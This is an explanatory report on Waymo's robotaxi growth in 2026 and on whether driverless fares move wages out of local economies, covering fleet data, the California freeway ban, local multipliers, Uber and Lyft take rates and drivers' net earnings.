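# Waymo's robotaxi expansion and the claim that driverless rides move wages out of local economies

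## Waymo's service and how far it has spread

Waymo, which is majority-owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, sells taxi rides in driverless cars. A passenger orders a car on a phone, as with Uber or Lyft, and the car (a robotaxi) drives itself to the pickup and then to the destination. By the fall of 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 of these cars in about 15 US cities. Besides the older worries about safety, the expansion has drawn an economic objection. Critics argue that most of a robotaxi fare leaves the local economy, whereas a human driver would spend it close to home.

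Waymo grew out of an ambitious long-term research project that Google started in about 2009, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts valued the company at about $30 billion around 2021, and investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026. Phoenix has had fully driverless rides for longer than any other Waymo city, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Waymo Secures $16 Billion to Expand Robotaxi Operations Worldwide*.

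### Ride-hailing with and without a driver

Uber and Lyft drivers in the US are generally independent contractors, not employees. They choose their own hours, provide their own cars and, in most places, get no hourly wage. When someone requests a ride, the platform (the company behind the app) quotes a price and offers the trip to a nearby driver. After the ride, it pays the driver for the trip and keeps the rest. The share it keeps is the platform fee rate. Some sources include insurance and taxes in this share and others don't, so figures for the same trip can differ widely.

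Gross earnings are what the driver receives, and net earnings are what remains after subtracting fuel, repairs, insurance and the car's loss of value.

Drivers are paid by the trip and earn little or nothing while waiting, so their income depends heavily on utilization, which Quartz defines as the share of online time that a driver spends carrying passengers. If a driver who is online for ten hours carries passengers for five of them instead of six, and the pay for each hour with passengers stays the same, the day's gross earnings fall by about a sixth.

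Robotaxis eliminate per-trip payments to drivers, but they also make idle time an expense. Someone has to pay to buy, charge, clean, insure and park the cars, whether or not anyone is riding. The cars also sometimes need human help. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

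### Where riders book a Waymo

In most of its cities, Waymo sells rides through its own app, so it sets the price and doesn't need another platform to find passengers.

In Austin and Atlanta, however, Waymo's cars are available only through Uber, and a request in the Uber app can bring either a human driver or a Waymo. Together the two cities had more than 500 Waymo cars in September 2026, about an eighth of the fleet. Waymo plans to end the exclusive partnership in January 2028 and take bookings in both cities through its own app, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the present experience a "crapshoot" because a rider who wants a Waymo may not get one.

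Waymo has a third arrangement in Nashville, where its partner is Lyft. Under the plan the companies announced in September 2025, riders would start on Waymo's app, Lyft's app would follow, and Lyft's fleet-management subsidiary would look after the cars. A year later Nashville had more than 100 Waymos. A list of Waymo's fleets from that month labels Austin and Atlanta as Uber cities but has no similar label for Nashville. This suggests Waymo's own app was still the main way to get a ride there, but the list doesn't show how many trips came through Lyft.

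### Cities, cars and rides

Counts of Waymo's cities range from 13 to 15, and much of the difference seems to come from where people draw the boundaries. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to riders at the start of September. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that Waymo's website showed 15 by late October, with 15 more "up next". In November, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave the company's figure as 13 operating areas.

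A city described as "open" may be open only to people who have signed up for access, since Waymo usually starts with them and admits everyone else later. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on October 14 that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could download the app and ride.

Waymo is guarded about fleet sizes, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown for September 1, 2026. It totals at least 3,800 cars, and most of the entries are minimums.

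| City | Cars | Service area (square miles) | Main booking app |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 | Waymo |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 | Waymo |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 | Waymo |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 | Uber |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 | Uber |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 | Waymo |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 | Waymo, with Lyft as partner |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | Waymo |
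| Orlando | over 50 | 60 | Waymo |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 | Waymo |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 | Waymo |
| Denver | dozens | 60 | Waymo |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 | Waymo |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 | Waymo |

More than half of Waymo's cars are still in California, and several of the newer cities have fewer than a hundred. In late October, Waymo expanded its coverage by nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That adds roughly a sixth to the total area in the table.

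Ride counts are less complete. Waymo's February funding announcement, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), reported 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by early 2026, in six metropolitan areas. Waymo expected to pass one million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Quartz.

The best recent numbers cover only California, where Waymo has to report its trips to the state's Public Utilities Commission. It completed 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, its busiest month in the state so far. Each car in the California fleet averaged about 24 rides a day, perhaps fewer, since the fleet figures are minimums. If cars in the other states were equally busy, the national total would have been a little over 600,000 rides a week, well short of a million. That estimate is rough and probably too high, because many of the other cities had only just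 opened.

Waymo's rides in California fell over the summer before September's record. Hubbard puts them at about 330,000 a week in April, 315,000 in June and an average of 288,000 across July and August. September's rides were up 50% on a year earlier but only about 8% on April, and the third quarter as a whole was 3% below the second. A pause in freeway driving from May to late July is a plausible cause of the dip, though Hubbard's earlier analysis had already found growth slowing in the first quarter.

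Waymo's California mileage rose 18% from the second quarter to the third, to 33.3 million miles, while rides fell. Cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. The average ride was 4.25 miles, and for each ride the cars drove almost four more miles without a rider.

Some empty driving is unavoidable, and human drivers do plenty of it on the way to pickups. But miles driven with no ride assigned rose most sharply, by half in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, been preparing new territory, or distributed its cars poorly while freeway access was only partly restored. Preparing new areas should lead to more rides later, and the freeway problem was temporary. Having more cars than demand requires would be a bigger problem, because Waymo is about to buy thousands more.

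### Expansion plans and the freeway order

Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, Dimauro (2026) reported on October 19 in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters. To meet both targets, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks and then add a thousand vehicles a month for a year, so some delay would not be surprising. Part of the growth will come from the Ojai, a new van that Waymo opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August, according to Washenko (2026) in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*.

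Waymo is paying for the cars partly with a $5 billion loan that it closed in October 2026, its first debt financing. The lead lenders were the investment firms PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. In February, Waymo had raised $16 billion by selling shares, with Alphabet again among the buyers.

Waymo needs outside money because it is still expensive to run, but its finances are hard to see because Alphabet reports them within a division called Other Bets. Hong notes that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Its revenue grew only 8% in a year when Waymo's California rides grew by about half. Other Bets also sells internet services and holds several smaller businesses, so neither its revenue nor its loss is a good measure of Waymo alone.

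Waymo plans to expand abroad to London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, also lists South Korea and several countries in continental Europe. In August, California regulators approved a much larger territory for the company. Waymo's filings there now cover 18 counties, up from five, though it has said it will expand into them gradually.

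On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, saying that its driverless cars there "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The main reason was that the cars kept entering active construction zones. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes the two recent cases the department singled out. Three Waymos drove into a work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were attempting to block traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions in these incidents.

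The order applies only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere else too. The suspension affects five of its operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continue. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the department that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

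Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this is the second halt in the state this year, and Waymo had already made changes after the first. The commercial effect could be larger than the short list of five areas suggests, because those areas contain most of the fleet and freeways matter most for longer trips. If the summer is a guide, ride counts for the last months of 2026 will look weak, and it will be hard to tell how much of that reflects demand.

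### Rivals and forecasts

Waymo is the largest robotaxi operator in the US, but it has competitors. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in a vehicle of its own design that has no steering wheel. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, operates mostly in Chinese cities such as Wuhan.

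How much of the market these companies will take is uncertain, but S&P Global, a financial-data firm, projects that robotaxis will make about 10% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and match human drivers' share around 2041, according to Quartz. Quartz also reports a projection that a robotaxi ride will cost over 60% less than a solo trip with a human driver.

Waymo is still far from ten percent of the market. Lyft, the smaller of the two big US platforms, reported more than 800 million rides in 2024, or about 15 million a week, and Uber is much larger. A tenth of the market would therefore be several million rides a week, while Waymo provided perhaps 600,000 a week in September. If Waymo had 20,000 cars, each as busy as its California cars were that month, it would provide a little over three million rides a week. That is the right order of magnitude for a tenth of the market, and Waymo would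 reach it two or three years before S&P's date, provided that it gets its cars on time and finds enough passengers.

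## The claim that robotaxi fares leave the city

At several million rides a week, robotaxis would take in enough money for cities to care where it goes. In 2026, Quartz gave the most direct version of the worry that this money leaves the city. Its example was an Uber or Lyft driver in Phoenix who pays rent, eats out and gets her car serviced there. When a Waymo replaces her, Quartz argued, the fare goes to Alphabet's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and Phoenix gets a limited number of maintenance and fleet jobs. Quartz warned that cities could end up with a service that collects riders' money and gives little of it back. The argument is plausible, but Quartz didn't support it with an estimate of how much of either fare stays in Phoenix.

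### Unions and city politicians

Unions usually talk about who profits from robotaxis. In Boston, the president of a local branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, said that driverless vehicles "only serve the interests of out-of-state Big Tech billionaires" (Teamsters, 2025). The union was backing an ordinance that would commission a study of the vehicles' effects on the city. Another local president told a hearing in Washington, D.C., that a bill to allow robotaxis there "doesn't benefit anyone outside of Silicon Valley billionaires" (Teamsters, 2026). In California, the union accused technology companies of wanting to "seize money that belongs to workers" (Teamsters, 2026).

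Ride-hailing drivers' own, newer organizations talk more about earnings. Members of the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union report lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Liza Ramsey of the union acknowledged that it has only anecdotes and screenshots, not aggregated data, and that higher gas and insurance costs could partly explain the changes. Monique McClain, co-president of the Tennessee Drivers' Union, told Nashville Scene that robotaxis are "a way to phase us out". Her weekly earnings for the same hours had already fallen from about $1,500 to between $600 and $800 before Waymo carried any passengers in Nashville.

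City politicians have mostly focused on jobs and safety. A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require a human "safety monitor" in each robotaxi, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes 2026) argues that protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger motive than safety. City leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed outright bans, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks*. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa 2026) says the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions have together kept the company out of New York. In October 2026, several groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned the Transportation Committee of economic and safety risks (Petersen 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

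The Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride-hailing after the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, objected. Wilkins (2026) describes this in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, drawing on the Boston Globe. Mark Fagan, a transportation consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the Globe that policymakers can't easily choose a direction until they know the total effect on society.

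### The reply from Waymo and its supporters

Waymo's answer is mainly about jobs. Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana told the New York Times that after a few years in several markets, "we haven't eliminated jobs in those markets" (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). Mawakana pointed to workers who change tires, run the fleets and build charging stations. Justin Kintz, Waymo's head of public policy, said it brings non-college and trade jobs to communities around the country. Waymo also pays for technician scholarships and has offered to create a $20 million fund for drivers who lose work.

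Supporters often cite a 2024 study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. It projected that deploying 9 million autonomous vehicles over 15 years would create more than 114,000 jobs, or about 190 for every 1,000 vehicles deployed in a year. The count includes people who build and distribute the vehicles as well as those who repair them. A worker who assembles robotaxis in another state adds nothing to wages in Atlanta, so the total is a poor guide to the effect on any one city.

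Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University who has studied these jobs, agrees that robotaxis create new kinds of work, such as remote monitoring and incident response. But Kaplan expects the new jobs to be fewer and more technical than driving, which has long been an entry-level job for immigrants and people without advanced training. Nashville Scene noted that many could also be remote, so Nashville wouldn't necessarily get them.

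Uber's position is less clear because it both sells Waymo rides and competes with Waymo. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says that human drivers on Uber in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money", and that Uber is recruiting fewer new drivers there, partly to protect existing drivers' earnings. Uber has also sided with a union to try to slow driverless cars. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, attributed this to Uber's rivalry with Waymo, not to concern for workers.

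### What the public expects

About 85% of Americans surveyed agreed with the unions that widespread use of driverless cars would cause ride-hailing and delivery drivers to lose their jobs, according to UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*. More than 46% expected the gap between higher and lower incomes to widen, and about 6% expected it to narrow. People with more education and income were more willing to ride in driverless cars, but also more likely to think the cars would worsen inequality and disrupt jobs.

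These results come from answers given in November 2021, when very few Americans could order a driverless ride, though news reports in 2026 presented the results as new. Behram Wali, an urban-planning researcher, and colleagues reanalyzed responses that the Pew Research Center had collected from 4,631 adults. Pew's own report, *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars*, found that 83% thought "many people" who drive for a living would "definitely" or "probably" lose their jobs.

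Opinion was more mixed in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 adult citizens. It found that 43% expected driverless cars to hurt the job market and 11% expected them to help it, while 24% expected harm to the economy overall and 19% expected a benefit. Many people evidently think driverless cars can hurt drivers without hurting the whole economy. Few respondents could have been speaking from experience, since the Pew Research Center found that only 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026. Neither the YouGov poll nor the 2021 survey is evidence about local spending, because they measured expectations of job losses rather than actual losses.

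### The argument in five premises

The claim needs more steps than its supporters usually spell out:

1. Much of an Uber or Lyft fare becomes local income, meaning wages, profits and rents received by people who live in the area.
2. Robotaxis replace human-driven rides and so reduce drivers' income.
3. Little of a robotaxi fare becomes local income.
4. Drivers who lose work do not earn as much elsewhere.
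5. Savings to riders and other gains do not make up the difference.

If all five premises are true, robotaxis leave a city's residents worse off as a group. Quartz's argument about Phoenix rests on the first and third. It depends on how much more money leaves the city from a robotaxi fare than from a human-driven one. Uber and Lyft have their headquarters in San Francisco, so part of a human-driven fare leaves Phoenix too. The smaller the driver's share after expenses, the less money Phoenix loses when a robotaxi replaces the driver.

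The unions mostly argue for the second and fourth premises, that robotaxis take drivers' work and that drivers have nothing as good to turn to. Mawakana disputes the second by saying that Waymo has eliminated no jobs, and the company answers the third and fourth with its fleet jobs and scholarships. If someone takes a Waymo instead of walking, no driver loses a fare, but the rider may have less to spend at a local restaurant, so the ride can still move some money out of the city.

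Critics rarely discuss the fifth premise, although a cheaper ride leaves the rider with money to spend on other things.

### Leakage and the local multiplier

A driver's income matters to other residents because the driver spends some of it nearby. Leakage is economists' term for the part of that spending that becomes income for people or firms elsewhere. Spending on gas has high leakage, while spending on haircuts has little because most of the price goes to a local barber and local rent.

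The local multiplier is the total local income that results from one dollar of initial local income. Let c be the share of income that residents spend, and m the share of that spending that becomes local income. One dollar of income then leads to cm dollars of further local income. The people who receive that money spend part of it, which adds (cm)² dollars, and so on. The total is 1 + cm + (cm)² + (cm)³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − cm).

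To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a driver earns $10 from a ride after expenses, residents spend 80% of their income (c = 0.8), and 40% of that spending becomes local income (m = 0.4).

| Round | Local income | Amount spent | Becomes local income in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $3.20 |
| 2 | $3.20 | $2.56 | $1.02 |
| 3 | $1.02 | $0.82 | $0.33 |
| 4 | $0.33 | $0.26 | $0.10 |
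| All rounds | about $14.70 | about $11.80 | about $4.70 |

The multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.47, so the driver's $10 becomes about $14.70 of local income. The result depends heavily on m. If only 20% of spending became local income, the total would be $11.90, and if 60% did, it would be $19.20. The definition of "local" also affects m. A driver who works in San Francisco but lives and shops in a distant suburb brings little income to the city, though the money may stay in the Bay Area.

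The multiplier only enlarges an existing loss. If a robotaxi ride produced $3 of local income where a ride with a driver produced $10, the initial shortfall would be $7, and re-spending would raise it to about $10.30. If both rides produced the same local income, there would be no shortfall to multiply. Re-spending also increases the local gains from robotaxis, because technicians buy lunch and riders spend some of what they save.

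The formula also assumes that the local economy has spare capacity, so a restaurant that loses a driver's business is left with an empty table. It works badly if another customer takes the table. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, make a similar criticism of standard regional models, which hold people's buying patterns fixed even when prices change. They cite an earlier model by Bartik in which higher local wages and prices cut a job multiplier from 1.5 to 1.13.

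### Why Moretti's job multipliers measure something else

In 2010, the economist Enrico Moretti published influential estimates of the local jobs multiplier for US metropolitan areas. Using census data from 1980 to 2000, he estimated that each new manufacturing job in a city led to 1.59 additional jobs in the rest of its economy. Bartik and Sotherland give the same estimate as 2.59 because they include the original job. Counted that way, Moretti's multiplier for high-tech industries was 5.9.

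Later work has mostly found smaller effects. In *Local multipliers in United States cities*, van Dijk (2015) reproduced the 1.59 from Moretti's own files, but got 0.84 after changing several choices, such as which services to treat as sold outside the city. In a revised version, *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities*, van Dijk (2017) estimated 1.6 to 1.7 but found no significant effect for low-wage jobs. Bartik and Sotherland estimated 1.3 to 1.8 for local labor markets. Their figure includes the original job, so only 0.3 to 0.8 jobs are additional. They found no support for a multiplier as large as 5.9.

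Even the best of these estimates don't show what happens to a $20 fare, because they measure jobs, not income. They also describe changes over many years, during which people move to a growing city and firms open there. Moretti studied industries that bring new money into a city by selling to customers elsewhere, while drivers, except when they carry tourists, mostly serve people who are already there. This difference may matter less than it seems, since Bartik and Sotherland found that growth in any industry has multiplier effects, including industries that sell locally.

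Research on public spending is somewhat closer to the question because it starts with a change in dollars spent. *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers* (Chodorow-Reich, 2019) reviews studies of what happens when spending rises in one region of a country or currency union, and settles on a multiplier of 1.8. That suggests re-spending is large enough to matter. But a government contract adds spending to a region, whereas a robotaxi ride often just changes who receives money the rider would have spent anyway.

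### Jobs, earnings, cities and nations

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Mawakana talks about jobs, while drivers in Atlanta complain about pay. Both could be right, because a contractor can stay on the app all year but get fewer trips. Khosrowshahi's claim about higher earnings raises a similar problem. If Uber recruits fewer drivers, those who remain may each earn more while drivers as a group earn less. A city's income depends on the group's total.

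Drivers' income is also only one part of a city's income. A city's total income could rise even as its drivers earned less, if riders saved enough and spent some of the savings locally. Drivers would have a good case for help even if the claim about the local economy were false.

Money that leaves Nashville usually doesn't leave the United States. Some of it pays Waymo's engineers, and some goes to Alphabet's shareholders, wherever they live. The Bay Area is unusual because it has both Waymo's largest fleet and Alphabet's headquarters, so a fare that goes to Mountain View hardly leaves the region. The claim is more persuasive for a place like Tampa.

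A transfer of income is different from a loss. If $10 that used to go to a driver goes to a shareholder instead, the driver is poorer and the shareholder is richer by the same amount. People may reasonably object on grounds of fairness, but the country's total income hasn't changed. If the former driver then finds other useful work, the country gets both the ride and the new work, and total income rises. If the driver can't find work, the country loses what that person could have produced.

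### The trade objection

An economist might object that every city buys most of what it uses from somewhere else. Nashville buys its phones and most of its food from outside, and pays for them by selling outsiders other things, such as hotel rooms and music. The money that leaves the city buys goods that make residents better off.

On this view, keeping money local isn't a gain in itself. If a ride costs $20 with a local driver and $14 in a robotaxi, riders who choose the driver keep more money in the city but pay $6 more for the same trip. A city that consistently tried to keep money local would also discourage online shopping and streaming services, which would make its residents poorer. The driver's time is also valuable and could be spent on work that a machine can't do.

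This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the claim, that every dollar leaving the city is a loss, but it depends on former drivers finding other work at similar pay. If they don't, the country as a whole may still gain, because higher profits and lower fares can outweigh the drivers' losses. The city may not, because it receives few of the profits. If former drivers stay idle or move away, its tax revenue also shrinks, while its streets and schools cost about as much as before.

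Some evidence suggests that local conditions matter in this way. Bartik and Sotherland found that job multipliers are modestly larger where a smaller share of working-age adults have jobs. In *Local Fiscal Multipliers and Fiscal Spillovers in the USA*, Auerbach, Gorodnichenko and Murphy found that US defense contracts in one place also raise income nearby, that the effect fades quickly with distance, and that the pattern fits models in which some workers and equipment are idle. If losses spread the way gains do, a fall in drivers' income would hurt the local area most, especially where jobs were already scarce. The trade objection mostly succeeds in a city where a former driver can find equally good work within weeks.

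## How much of an Uber or Lyft fare stays in the city

The first premise is that much of an Uber or Lyft fare becomes local income. Almost all of that income comes through the driver, because both companies are based in San Francisco. The amount that stays in the city therefore depends mainly on how much the driver receives and how much of that goes to car expenses.

The most recent national averages come from Gridwise, a company that collects trip records from drivers. Its *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) reports that the average Uber ride cost $24.62 in the second quarter of 2026, and that Uber's platform fee averaged $5.30. Drivers on Uber and Lyft together received an average of $15.78 per trip. If that figure held for Uber alone, about $3.50 would remain for insurance, taxes and other charges. Fuel, repairs and other car costs take roughly a quarter of the driver's pay,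 which leaves the driver about $12, or about half of what the rider paid.

Half is a reasonable first guess, but people disagree about nearly every step.

### What the platform keeps

Uber said it kept 21% of each fare on average in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. In Gridwise's data, average fees were about 22% of the average price at Uber and 16% at Lyft.

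Critics' estimates of the companies' share are often about twice as high. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (Ocampo, 2025), a fact sheet from the workers' advocacy group National Employment Law Project, put both companies' share at around 40% on average and as high as 70% on some rides. Drivers Union's *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) estimated Uber's share in Seattle in 2024 at 35%, or $13.06 of an average $37.07 fare. The union collected tax summaries from 347 drivers, covering 1.4 million trips since 2019, and subtracted what Uber paid the drivers from what riders paid.

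Much of this gap seems to come from insurance and other charges that Uber leaves out of its share. Ocampo reproduces an Uber pay statement that shows 45% of riders' payments going to the driver, 17% to Uber, and 38% to taxes and "operational expenses". Uber would call its share 17%, while Ocampo calls it 55%. Ocampo's method is more useful for studying a city's economy, because most of the money that doesn't reach the driver leaves the city. The exceptions include city fees and insurance claims paid to local hospitals and body shops.

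It is hard to tell how much of the insurance charge pays for insurance. The charge for insurance and operating expenses is nearly 20% of a ride's price, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026). Uber says the amount "is not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs". Jalopnik also reports that the premiums go to Aleka, an Uber-owned insurer that, unlike public insurers, doesn't have to publish its payouts. Vince Fong, a Republican congressman, has said that insurance accounts for about a third of a fare in California and nearly half in Los Angeles. He was defending a measure to limit the companies' liability, so he had a reason to prefer high numbers.

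Estimates also differ because drivers no longer get a fixed percentage of the fare. In 2022, Uber and Lyft began calculating the rider's price and the driver's pay separately. In one example from Ocampo, the rider paid $72.75 and the driver got $24.82, or 34%. Such examples show how large the gap can be, but they may not be typical, because drivers are more likely to share screenshots of bad trips than of ordinary ones.

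Uber tends to take a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, at least in Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers and finds that Uber's cut rose after it introduced dynamic pricing. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) quotes lead author Reuben Binns: "The higher the value of the trip, the more of a cut Uber takes."

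This makes the choice of average important. Suppose a platform keeps $2 of a $10 ride and $20 of a $50 ride. Its average rate across the two rides is 30%, but it has kept 37% of the money. Local income depends on the second number. Expensive rides also explain why Uber's average price of $24.62 is so far above its median of $18.01.

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School has produced some of the highest estimates of Uber's share of fares. In 2025, Sherman found that it had risen from about 32% when the new pricing began to 42% by the end of 2024. A second study, published in 2026, found that Uber now keeps more than half the fare on some rides. It used nine years of records from drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa who had completed about 50,000 trips, but there were only three of them, a very small sample. A driver in Portland, Oregon, got a similar result from six test trips for Consumer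 Reports, receiving $66 of about $126 in fares, or 52%.

Drivers' share of the fare fell in 2025. Riders paid nearly 10% more per trip and platform fees rose by over 33%, while drivers' gross pay rose only 3.6%, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, drivers' pay per trip was 7.6% higher than a year earlier, a slightly smaller increase than in Uber's average price.

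Drivers probably receive between 50% and 70% of what riders pay, and 60% is a fair middle estimate. Gridwise's $15.78 is 64% of Uber's average price and 80% of Lyft's, and the combined figure should be closer to Uber's because Uber provides more rides. But the $15.78 appears to include tips, which averaged $1.58 a trip in 2025. Without tips, it would be 58% of Uber's price.

### Lyft's 70% guarantee

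Lyft promises drivers at least 70% of what riders pay each week, after "external fees". If a driver's total for the week falls short, Lyft pays the difference. The guarantee applies to the weekly total, so Lyft can keep more than 30% of a particular ride.

Lyft's promise is weaker than it sounds because Lyft deducts external fees before calculating the driver's guaranteed share. If riders pay $1,000 for a driver's trips in a week and external fees come to $300, Lyft has to pay the driver only $490, or 70% of the remaining $700. The Uber driver in Ocampo's example got 45% of riders' payments, but 73% of what remained after taxes and operating expenses. A similar guarantee at Uber, with all those expenses deducted first, would not have raised that driver's pay.

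Lyft introduced the guarantee in its major markets in February 2024 and elsewhere in the country three months later. It also began showing drivers what each rider had paid. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses the delay to study the effects in Los Angeles and two neighboring markets. Lyft supplied data on about 47 million rides but did not pay for the research. Drivers came under the new policy after dropping off a passenger in the Los Angeles market. The study compares them with similar drivers who had not yet done so, and compares some drivers with themselves a year earlier.

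Drivers worked 9% to 33% more hours per week on Lyft, depending on the comparison, and spent more of their working time with passengers. Their hourly earnings rose by 18% in the most conservative comparison and by more than 70% in the least conservative one. Lyft's revenue per driver-hour rose by 10% to 63%.

The larger earnings figures may be misleading. The data include every driver in every week, and weeks without driving appear to count as zero earnings per hour. If the guarantee persuaded someone to drive in a week they would otherwise have taken off, their hourly earnings would appear to rise from zero to a normal rate. The study also measures working time from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger, which leaves out much of the time drivers spend waiting.

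Li and colleagues measured how drivers responded to the policy, not how much of the average fare they receive. Drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from Uber to Lyft. Preliminary results showed larger effects among drivers who also used other platforms. If drivers simply switched apps, Los Angeles gained less income than Lyft's data suggest.

### What drivers earn after costs

HR&A Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025) has the most detailed recent estimates of net earnings. Uber commissioned the study and supplied random samples of drivers' weekly records for 2024.

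| City | Gross pay per hour | Car and phone costs per hour | Net pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $29.35 | $6.34 | $23.01 |
| Philadelphia | $27.83 | $6.54 | $21.29 |
| Portland | $29.08 | $7.26 | $21.82 |

Drivers' expenses took 22% to 25% of their gross pay. The consultants counted fuel, maintenance, loss of value from extra miles, and the added cost of ride-hailing insurance and unlimited phone data. They left out car loans and the value a car loses with age, reasoning that most drivers would own a car anyway. This makes driving look better paid, as does their decision to count waiting time only when it led directly to an accepted ride.

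Leaving out the cost of acquiring the vehicle makes sense for someone who drives a few evenings a week in the family car. It makes less sense for full-time drivers. Tom Slee, who has studied Chicago's public ride-hailing data, argues in *Uber in Chicago* that many of them buy or lease a vehicle specifically for the work, so their costs should include it.

HR&A Advisors counted only 53% of the car rental fees paid by full-time renters in Chicago as a cost of driving for Uber, because that was the estimated share of their miles driven on Uber. The remaining miles may include trips for Lyft, which are also work. Counting the whole rental fee would raise these drivers' costs from 32 to about 49 cents a mile. At that rate, their costs would be roughly $9 an hour, or about 31% of gross pay.

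Fuel has also become more expensive since 2024. *The 2026 Gas Report* (Gridwise, 2026) puts the extra cost for a full-time driver at $20 to $30 a week. Full-time drivers in Chicago worked an average of 43.5 hours a week, so the extra cost to them would be about 50 to 70 cents an hour.

*Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also studies Chicago, using the city's trip records from 2018 to 2023. It can't be used to check these numbers because it counts the rider's total payment as the driver's earnings, without subtracting the platform's share or the cost of the car. The records don't identify drivers, so the researchers linked trips that were close in time and place and assigned them to hypothetical drivers. Rider payments came to about $27 to $46 an hour across the groups of hypothetical drivers in 2023. The text mistakenly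 gives $12.74 an hour for a group working mainly on the South Side. The paper's results list $12.74 as the amount per trip and $26.76 as the amount per hour.

An older study by Manzo and Bruno, *On-Demand Workers, Sub-Minimum Wages*, estimated net pay in Chicago at $12.30 to $13.62 an hour, below the city's minimum wage at the time. They subtracted taxes as well as expenses to make their estimate comparable with an employee's wage, so the gap between it and HR&A's $23.01 does not only reflect higher pay.

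### Where the car money goes

Most of the money that goes to a driver's expenses leaves the city. HR&A Advisors estimated costs of about 33 cents a mile for a Chicago driver who owns the car. Fuel accounts for 13 cents, depreciation for 10, maintenance for 8, and insurance and phone data for most of the rest. The fuel and the car usually come from elsewhere, although the local gas station and dealer keep a little of the money. Loan payments mostly leave the city too, unless the lender is a local bank or credit union.

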